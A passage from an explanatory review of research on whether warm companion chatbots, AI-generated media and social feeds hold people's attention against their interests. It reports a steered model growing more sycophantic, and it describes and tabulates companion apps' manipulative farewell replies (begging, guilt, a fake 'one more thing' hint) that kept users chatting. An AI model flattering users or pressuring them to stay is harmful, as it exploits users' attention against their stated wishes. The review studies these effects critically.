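To find the vector v, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They used it on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

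Users can persuade a chatbot to abandon written instructions to be warm or cold, so the study used steering instead, although instructions would have been easier. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, chatbots that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate test, 297 people confirmed that the replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking at higher doses and still made sense.

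The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the researchers used in the trials. The trials therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each was randomly assigned one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). A random half discussed their emotional lives and the other half discussed UK policy. Separately, a random half got a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. This helped show which effects require repeated contact.

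### A month of daily conversations

After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. Participants found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

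If these results hold for commercial chatbots, the immediate ratings that developers train on overstate how much people will value a chatbot's warm manner after a month.

Attachment developed differently. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week," a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all doses, and somewhat faster at the higher ones, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, participants felt less and less that the chatbot understood them.

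Relationship-seeking chatbots also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points. A single session had no detectable effect on this measure a month later.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5. At the highest dose, the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims about its own life seem to have put people off. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at λ = 0.28, so many commercial chatbots could become warmer before users began to object. A company that used trial and error to make its chatbot more engaging might well end up near the dose that creates the most attachment.

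The trials included one behavioral measure of attachment. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and didn't change their pay. After a month of conversations, 44 percent said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had had one session. But participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking chatbots than to relationship-avoiding ones, so this measure only partly supports the survey answers.

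The month of conversations had little effect on emotional or social health. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations (SD) for emotional health and 0.04 SD for social health, and the margins of error rule out a difference much larger than 0.1 SD in either direction. Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD.

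Participants' ideas about AI changed more than their health did. Those with relationship-seeking chatbots moved 14 points toward seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. They also moved about 5 points toward believing that AI systems are conscious, although most still thought they weren't.

### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, which he drew from his experiments on rats. For each participant, they estimated whether liking (how engaging and likeable the person found the chatbot) and wanting (separation distress) rose or fell over the month.

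| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose and wanting fell | 13.8% |
| Wanting rose and liking fell | 23.0% |

The researchers regard the last pattern as a sign that dependence may be forming. To measure how much the chatbot's manner contributed, they used a figure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm:

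number needed to harm = 1/(risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

Relationship-seeking chatbots produced one additional case for every 23 people exposed, compared with relationship-avoiding ones. That is a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points, so most of the people who showed this pattern would probably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding chatbot too. The difference was larger, about 9 points or one additional case for every 11 people, between emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot and political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one. The first combination is closer to how people use companions in real life.

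The 23 percent figure needs careful reading because the method counts any rise or fall, however slight, and separation distress rose for most people as the study came to an end. Sadness is also a doubtful measure of wanting. People can feel sad when an evening class that has begun to bore them ends, without wanting to go back. Berridge measured wanting by what his animals did, but these participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot every weekday and were paid to do so. The trials therefore couldn't show whether they would have kept returning on their own.

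The results have other limitations. Almost all the measures were self-reports. Llama-3.1-70B is much smaller than the leading commercial models, and a model that converses better might stay appealing for longer. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month of conversations or the single session, so differences between those groups could have other causes. Everyone in the main trial talked to a chatbot, so the random assignment lets us compare warm chatbots with cold ones, but not using a chatbot with going without one.

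The trials still support part of the reward-hacking view. Relationship-seeking chatbots scored well on immediate appeal and increased attachment, but they didn't make people healthier or less lonely. The trials don't show that the average person was worse off, and 93 percent of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

### Do chatbots relieve loneliness?

Some experiments suggest that people benefit from companion chatbots. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made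 people lonelier. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each.

A larger experiment by the same team, with 1,381 people, helps explain the effect. A caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an assistant that gave help without emotion reduced it by 2.1. The main difference was that the caring chatbot made people feel heard.

De Freitas and colleagues had 314 people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They were about 6 points less lonely after each session than before it. A control group that only answered the daily questions about loneliness also became less lonely during the week, at a similar rate. The chatbot brought relief each day, but there is little sign that the relief built up over the week.

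Longer trials that measured people's general loneliness have found no such benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students each spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9 percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' moods after a conversation but did no more for their loneliness than the journal did.

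Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students were more likely to support a person in return. A fellow student can also become a friend on campus, which a chatbot can't. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companion chatbots might still help people with fewer chances to meet others, such as isolated older adults.

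Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that at a follow-up four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. The students in the UBC trial were also more likely to keep texting each other than to keep talking to Sam. These apps don't seem especially hard to stop using for people who didn't seek out a companion.

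Researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), with 981 people over four weeks. They randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither variation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures.

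These findings conflict less than they first appear to. A chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for an hour and still leave them just as lonely at the end of the month. Results also depend on the comparison, since chatbots do better than sitting alone for 15 minutes but worse than contact with a new acquaintance. And researchers who assign a few minutes of conversation a day learn little about what happens to people who choose to spend hours.

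Heavy users are harder to study because people who are already unhappy may use chatbots more. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. But the associations were weak, and the researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so some people may have turned to the app because they had already lost touch with friends.

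Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking the services. The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Emotional state and broader well-being didn't change significantly.

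Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers, and 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they had asked family members for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot may therefore reduce people's contact with each other just by being convenient, without forming a bond or exploiting a need for approval, and that social harm would not be much like reward hacking.

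### What happens when users say goodbye

People often tell a companion chatbot that they are leaving, which gives researchers an unusually clear view of what a user wants at that moment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11 to 23 percent of conversations on three chatbots, and more often in longer conversations.

They then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said that it was time to go. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and counted those that used emotional pressure to keep the user there. Such replies made up 59 percent of the total for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai, an average of 37.4 percent across these five apps.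 Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

The companies have a motive, since longer use can bring in more money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases. But the test can't show whether they intended these replies. A model playing a clingy character might have learned them from fiction.

The researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye message. The chatbot answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

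| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Tells the user they are leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

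Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than a plain goodbye did, and the hint kept them the longest, about six times as long. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained much of the hint's effect and that anger led people to write more in response to all five replies. Enjoyment explained none of these effects. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only to be polite.

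This is a small but fairly clear example of a product gaining engagement by working against what its users want. The study compared the tactic with a plain goodbye, users had said they wanted to leave, and their measured enjoyment did not improve. They lost about 80 seconds at most, and we don't know how people would react to the same tactic every night.

The last column helps show whether users punish products that manipulate them. People resented the begging and the grabbed arm, and many said they would quit an app that did this. They didn't resent the hint, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Competition may therefore discourage the crudest tactics but not the hint, which was the most effective.

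### People who say they are addicted

The average user in these trials tells us little about people whose lives revolve around a chatbot. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums in which people described addictive use. The researchers attribute much of the appeal to what they call the AI Genie, the fact that users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. They identified three types:

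- **Escapist Roleplay**, in which people lose themselves in stories that they act out with the chatbot.
- **Pseudosocial Companion**, in which the chatbot takes the place of a friend or partner.
- **Epistemic Rabbit Hole**, in which people can't stop asking questions and following up the answers.

Users of all three types described familiar signs of addiction, such as conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to stop. The types may need different remedies. For example, finding a substitute activity seemed to help most with role-play.

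Shen and colleagues found these posts by searching for words such as "addiction," "hooked" and "obsession," so the sample favors people who report a problem. The posts show that some people feel unable to stop and describe what that is like, but they can't show how common the problem is. No clinician assessed whether any of these people would meet the criteria for a behavioral addiction. The third type also suggests that a chatbot can hold someone's attention for too long without acting like a friend.

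Leaving can also be painful. In 2025, Character.AI warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared," along with their chats and memories. Sometimes the company ends the relationship instead. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who become dependent on them, cites a study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose members grieved when companies replaced one version of a model with another.

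*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the effects of such changes probably vary with the kind of relationship and how the change happens. Grief is good evidence that a user had become attached, but people also grieve for things that were good for them. To judge whether a companion had helped or harmed someone, we would need to know what their life was like before they had it and whether they saw more of other people after it was gone.

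## Can AI make entertainment more compelling than anything in nature?

Generative AI produces stories, songs, pictures, videos and conversation. Some writers expect these to act on people as supernormal stimuli, drawing stronger responses than the natural things they imitate. The concept of supernormal stimuli comes from experiments on animals.

### Eggs, bills and beer bottles

The biologist Niko Tinbergen made the effect famous in the mid-twentieth century. A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. When Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed chicks a range of models, a thin red rod with white bands near the tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Adult birds make similar mistakes. Mishra's *Irresistible by Design* describes how the oystercatcher ignores its own small, speckled eggs in favor of a plaster egg the size of the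 bird itself.

This preference does oystercatchers little harm in the wild, because they never come across an egg that big. A rule such as "sit on the larger egg" can work well among real eggs, and there has been no selection pressure for an upper limit.

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Ants attacked one male as he tried. The bottles were shiny and brown, like a female's wing cases, and had rows of small bumps that reflected light in a similar way.

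Researchers can call a stimulus supernormal only if they have compared it with the natural one and found that it produces a stronger response. Tinbergen's rod meets this standard. The beer bottle may not, because Gwynne and Rentz put out bottles and watched what came, without offering the male beetles a choice between a bottle and a female. The bottle could have been just a good imitation. Likewise, an AI-generated song that passes for a human one is a good imitation, but it would have to draw listeners away from human songs to be supernormal.

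### Which claims about people have experiments behind them?

Mishra extends Barrett's argument about people to chatbots, which offer endless patience and attention without the friction of real relationships. He relies on analogy and reports of individual tragedies. The UBC trial counts against his case, since students were more willing to keep texting each other than to keep texting the chatbot.

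The evidence is better for food. In a trial published in 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had 20 adults live in a clinic for a month, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two. The researchers matched the meals they served for calories, sugar, fat and fiber, and let people eat as much as they liked. People ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, yet they rated the two diets as similarly pleasant. Eating more without enjoying it more recalls Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, although people also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, which could explain part of the difference.

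Most experiments on AI-generated material ask people to rate it. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) cites a study by Nightingale and Farid in which people found computer-generated faces more trustworthy than real ones. This meets the definition in a narrow sense, since the artificial faces got the stronger response, but no one has reported that such faces draw people away from their families.

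### Designing pictures for a neuron

Neuroscientists have come closer to building a supernormal stimulus on purpose. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used recordings from macaque monkeys to design images while the animals watched. The images came from a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The search went as follows:

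1. Generate a set of pictures and show them to the monkey.
2. Score each picture by how strongly a chosen neuron in the visual cortex fires.
3. Take the lists of numbers behind the best pictures, mix them and make small random changes.
4. Generate new pictures from the new lists, and repeat.

The evolved pictures activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. The search required only the neuron's firing rate, not a theory of what the neuron responds to. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) later evaluated the method on artificial neurons, allowing comparisons that would take far too long with living ones.

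In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a computer model of the macaque visual system to predict how neurons would respond to any picture, then used it to design pictures that would push the response as high as possible. Many of these pictures produced stronger responses than any natural image the researchers had tested.

In principle, a media company could adjust its videos directly to a viewer's reactions, as Ponce and colleagues adjusted pictures to a neuron's firing. It could instead train a model to predict those reactions and optimize the videos against the predictions.

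### Sentences that excite the brain

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applied the model-based approach to people. Five participants read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers measured the average response of the language network, a group of regions mostly on the left side of the brain that processes both speech and text. They also ran the sentences through GPT2-XL, an early language model, and worked out how to predict the brain's response from the model's internal activity.

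They then used these predictions to pick 500 sentences from about 1.8 million existing ones: 250 that should produce a strong response ("drive sentences") and 250 that should produce a weak one ("suppress sentences"). New participants read both kinds, along with ordinary sentences.

| Experiment | Participants | Drive sentences, compared with ordinary ones | Suppress sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
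|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in mixed order | 3 | 85.7% stronger | 97.5% weaker |
| Sentences grouped by kind | 4 | 12.9% stronger | 56.6% weaker |

The direction was the same in both experiments, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers presented the sentences. They also had the computer rewrite random sentences instead of searching for existing ones. In two people, the rewritten sentences raised the response by 57 percent, but the method failed to lower it. The results in the table came from selecting among existing sentences, which is closer to what a feed does than a generator.

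The model also predicted brain responses in people whose data was not used to train it. Across 1,500 sentences, the predicted and actual responses in these new participants had a correlation of 0.43. An optimizer may therefore be able to influence someone without data from that person, as long as people respond in similar ways.

### Why a strong response isn't desire

Few people would read drive sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will" for pleasure. The suppress sentences included "We were sitting on the couch," which could come from many popular novels. Tuckute and colleagues found that the language network's response depended largely on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. Odd sentences probably take the network more effort to process, and readers don't usually seek that out.

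Visual neurons are also a poor guide to what an animal wants. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), a single neuron may respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. One hypothesis is that such neurons detect features shared by many unrelated objects. A picture that makes the neuron fire faster than ever contains a lot of some feature, but the picture may not interest the monkey. Ponce and colleagues recorded from visual areas, not from the dopamine system that Berridge linked to wanting.

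*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) found that evolved pictures resembled the parts of ordinary photographs that drew monkeys' gaze, which suggests some connection with attention. Attention is closer to what a feed measures, but people also look at things they find upsetting, such as car crashes.

A direct test would evolve pictures by selecting those that an animal or person works hardest to see, then check whether the subject works harder for them than for natural rewards, such as food or the sight of a companion. The neural experiments suggest that such a search is feasible, because they show that software can find unusually strong stimuli using only a measured response. Nobody knows how the resulting pictures would compare with natural rewards.

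### Cheap to make, rarely played

People often conflate three claims about AI-generated entertainment: that it is cheap to make, that people like it, and that companies can optimize it in real time for a single viewer. The evidence for the first is strongest in music. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. They account for only 1–3 percent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning someone faked the plays, typically to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to these tracks is as low as 0.15–0.45 percent of all streams.

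AI tracks' small share of streams may not mean that listeners dislike them. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists, so most users would have to search for them. New uploads also compete with decades of older music. Most new songs by humans get few plays too, so a large share of uploads needn't lead to a large share of streams.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that about 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey in eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a library of thousands is weak evidence that someone likes AI-generated music, but these results suggest that people add such songs without realizing what they are. In an earlier blind test with two AI-generated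 songs and one real one, 97 percent of people couldn't tell the difference.

Listeners are curious about generated music but not eager for it. In the 2026 survey, 61 percent of streaming users said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, and 41 percent wanted to filter it out. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in these findings, but the play counts are hard to dismiss. So far, people have mistaken generated music for human-made music far more often than they have been captivated by it.

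### Do people like it better?

AI does better at written fiction. Klinge and colleagues took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a fiction competition. They had GPT-4o extract the premise of each, such as a parent's guilt over a child's death, and write a new story from the premise alone. Then 101 readers compared the stories in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. In 67 percent of the ratings, readers enjoyed the AI story more.

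The researchers also asked which story was kitschier. They first had readers choose a definition of kitsch, because people in a pilot study had meant very different things by the word.

| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | Ratings that called the AI story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged or manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
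| Quirky or ironic, for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

The first two definitions are close to those scholars use. Readers who took kitsch to mean easy reading had an 80 percent chance of preferring the AI story when they thought it was the kitschier one, and a 52 percent chance when they thought the human story was kitschier. Klinge and colleagues trace this to training. Predicting the next word favors conventional phrasing, and training on human ratings favors whatever most people like immediately. They cite work by Porter and Machery, which found that readers liked poems by an early version of ChatGPT more than poems by humans, partly because the AI poems were more straightforward.

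Like the gull chick's red rod, kitsch isolates the features that trigger a response, such as a dead child's stuffed lion in one of the generated stories, and leaves out whatever might get in the way. But the experiment measured how much paid readers enjoyed a few very short stories, which doesn't show whether people would want a hundred of them. The extra appeal of warm chatbots, after all, faded within a month in Kirk and colleagues' trials, and people liked moderate warmth best.

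The human stories were also easier to beat than a good feed would be. A jury had picked them, presumably for literary merit, whereas a recommender picks what a particular reader is likely to enjoy. For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose that the appeal of stories to a reader follows a bell curve, with the same spread for human and generated ones. A 67 percent preference then means that the average generated story is about 0.6 standard deviations (SD) more appealing than the average human one. But the best of 100 human stories will typically be about 2.5 SD above the human average, so a recommender that could reliably find it would offer the reader something much more appealing than a generated story chosen at random.

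Companies can also select among generated stories, and low costs let them produce more to choose from. But under the same assumptions, picking the best of 1,000 stories instead of the best of 100 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations. Generating more stories therefore brings diminishing returns unless the generator improves.

### The AI video feeds

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched the Sora app, which worked much like TikTok but showed only generated videos. Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. The app has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

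Downloads usually fall after a launch, so the number of people who kept using Sora is more informative. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the app grew to about a million users and then dropped to around 500,000. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives a much higher 4.7 million monthly users in March, probably because the two counts cover different periods. By either count, Sora's audience was always far smaller than those of the large video platforms.

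Sora also cost about $1 million a day to run, while one estimate puts its total revenue from in-app purchases at $2.1 million. OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products, and some people inside the company worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand. OpenAI might have closed a product this expensive even if it had a modest following, so the closure is only weak evidence about viewers' tastes.

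OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had more trouble with a rival app, TikTok. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that he made himself use it to learn from it while his company was building Sora. He said he became "addicted," and he deleted the app after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. This is only an anecdote, but the feed that held his attention mostly selected among other people's videos and generated none of its own.

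Viewers may also prefer to see generated videos mixed in with other videos. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026), a piece of investor research, argues that people mainly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, where their friends and large audiences already were. Generated videos can be popular even if a feed of nothing else struggles. Klinge and colleagues mention a YouTube channel of generated videos that had 600,000 subscribers in 2025, with some videos reaching 20 million views.

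Meta is still pursuing the idea with Vibes, a feed of short generated videos it launched in the Meta AI app in 2025. In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's systems would "generate great personalized content" and that viewers might one day tap on a video and step into it, according to Techyes' *Mark zuckerberg meta earnings q4 2025*. OpenAI may return as well, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described such a plan in October 2026.

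### Training a generator on engagement

The most worrying possibility is a generator that learns from engagement, as Ponce and colleagues' search learned from a neuron's responses. Sacra says the owners of TikTok, YouTube and Kuaishou's apps train their video generators on their enormous stocks of video and their records of how people responded to it. Sacra does not report any resulting gain in viewing, so it is unclear whether the engagement data has made the generated videos more gripping.

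Researchers have measured gains for AI-optimized text. Besides the chatbot that Han and colleagues trained to earn hearts, Meta has trained a model, AdLlama, to write variations of advertisers' text, favoring wording like that of ads people had clicked on. Meta's researchers reported in 2025 that, in a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, click-through rates were 6.7 percent higher than with a version trained to imitate good ads, or about 107 clicks for every 100. That gain is valuable to an advertiser, but it is far from making ads irresistible.

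Both systems learned from large numbers of people. Optimizing video for one viewer in real time is harder, partly because one viewer provides so little feedback. A neuron responds to a picture within a fraction of a second, so an experimenter can test thousands of pictures in a session. Someone who watches 15-second videos for an hour reacts to only 240, and some of those reactions will reflect distractions, such as a ringing phone, more than the video. A company can compensate by learning from millions of viewers first and then adjusting to the individual, much as Tuckute and colleagues predicted the responses of people they had never scanned.

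Personal videos also can't spread their cost over many viewers. If a creator spends $200 on a video that a million people watch, it costs 0.02 cents per view. A 10-cent clip generated for one person is far cheaper to make but costs 500 times as much per view, so it would have to hold that person's attention much better to be worthwhile. Falling computing costs will narrow the gap.

If generated entertainment ever becomes more compelling than anything in nature, it may well do so in conversation before it does in video. Generating text already costs little enough to write for one reader at a time, and a chatbot gets the reader's reaction in every message. It can also learn to treat individual users differently, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

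## Does the harm show up in whole populations?

A loss too small for most users to notice could still matter if billions of people share it. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* counts 5.66 billion active social media accounts in October 2025, equal to more than two-thirds of the world's population, although some accounts are duplicates or fakes. Researchers can't fully determine how social media affects a population from trials with individual volunteers, because a product that nearly everyone uses also changes life for people who don't use it.

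### Has social media use peaked?

Time on social media has fallen in many countries, though we would expect it to keep rising if companies were steadily increasing their hold on people's attention. The Irish Times' *Has social media finally peaked* (2025) describes an analysis by GWI, a research company, of the online habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. Time on social media peaked in 2022, and by the end of 2024 people aged 16 and over in developed countries averaged 2 hours and 20 minutes a day, almost 10 percent less than at the peak. The fall was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users.

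North America was the exception. Use there was still rising in 2024 and was 15 percent higher than in Europe. S&P Global (2025) found that American adults in Generation Z averaged 5.1 hours a day in 2025, up from 4.5 in 2023. Apptopia's *Americans’ Social App Usage Is Up. Its Share of Screen Is not*, using a panel of US devices, reports a record of 2.91 hours a day across all ages in March 2026. Yet social media's share of phone time fell from 43.6 percent in April to 41.4 percent in July, because people were spending even more time on other apps.

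Estimates also depend on what researchers count. The table combines figures from the Survey Center on American Life (2026), Common Sense Media (2026), DataReportal, and Mediaworks (2025), which summarizes research by the UK regulator Ofcom.

| Group | Activity | Typical time a day |
|---|---|---|
| US teenagers | Social media | at least 2 h 48 min |
| US teenagers | All screen entertainment | about 8 h |
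| Women aged 16–24 in 54 countries | Social and video feeds | 3 h 41 min |
| All online adults in 54 countries | Social and video feeds | 2 h 39 min |
| UK adults aged 18–24 | Anything online | 6 h 20 min |
| UK adults aged 65 and over | Anything online | 3 h 20 min |

The decline since 2022 is evidence against the idea that better software keeps increasing the time people spend on social media, at least outside North America. People may have moved some of that time to YouTube, which GWI usually treats as a video service rather than a social network. Their reasons for using social media have also changed. Since 2014, the share who use it to keep in touch with friends, express themselves or meet new people has fallen by more than a quarter, while more people open the apps just to fill spare time. Someone could easily spend 10 percent less time on a feed than in 2022 and get much less out of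 it, so trends in hours are weak evidence about harm.

### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen people to leave a platform for a time. They choose at random because unhappy people may use social media more. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues ran such an experiment with 2,897 Facebook users. Those who left for four weeks improved by about 0.09 standard deviations (SD) on an index of well-being, and people who were unhappier at the start benefited more.

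A much larger pair of experiments followed before the 2020 presidential election, in partnership with Meta. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 percent could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks, and the others could earn $25 by staying off for the first week only. Because everyone took part in a deactivation, there was less risk that people would report feeling better just because they thought they should.

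Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook helped about a fifth as much as a typical treatment.

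The averages may hide larger effects on some people. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group defined by age and sex. People aged 35 and over benefited most from leaving Facebook. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so other researchers need to repeat them before anyone relies on them.

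People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps. Those who left Facebook used it 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total app use fell by only 9 minutes. The experiments therefore mainly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and a break from all feeds might do more good. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and it took place in the weeks before a tense election, which may not be typical.

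Meta also ran its own deactivation study. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) covers filings by US school districts suing the company. In 2020, in a project code-named Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents. The filings allege that Meta then ended the research and withheld the results.

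Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects," Fast Company reported. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may say they feel better after leaving it. This objection is reasonable, and it applies to some extent to every deactivation experiment, since participants always know they have left. But some Meta staff disagreed with the company's view. Firstpost quotes one who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Press accounts give the direction of the effects but not their size, so Mercury is better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm Facebook does.

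### Leaving alone and leaving together

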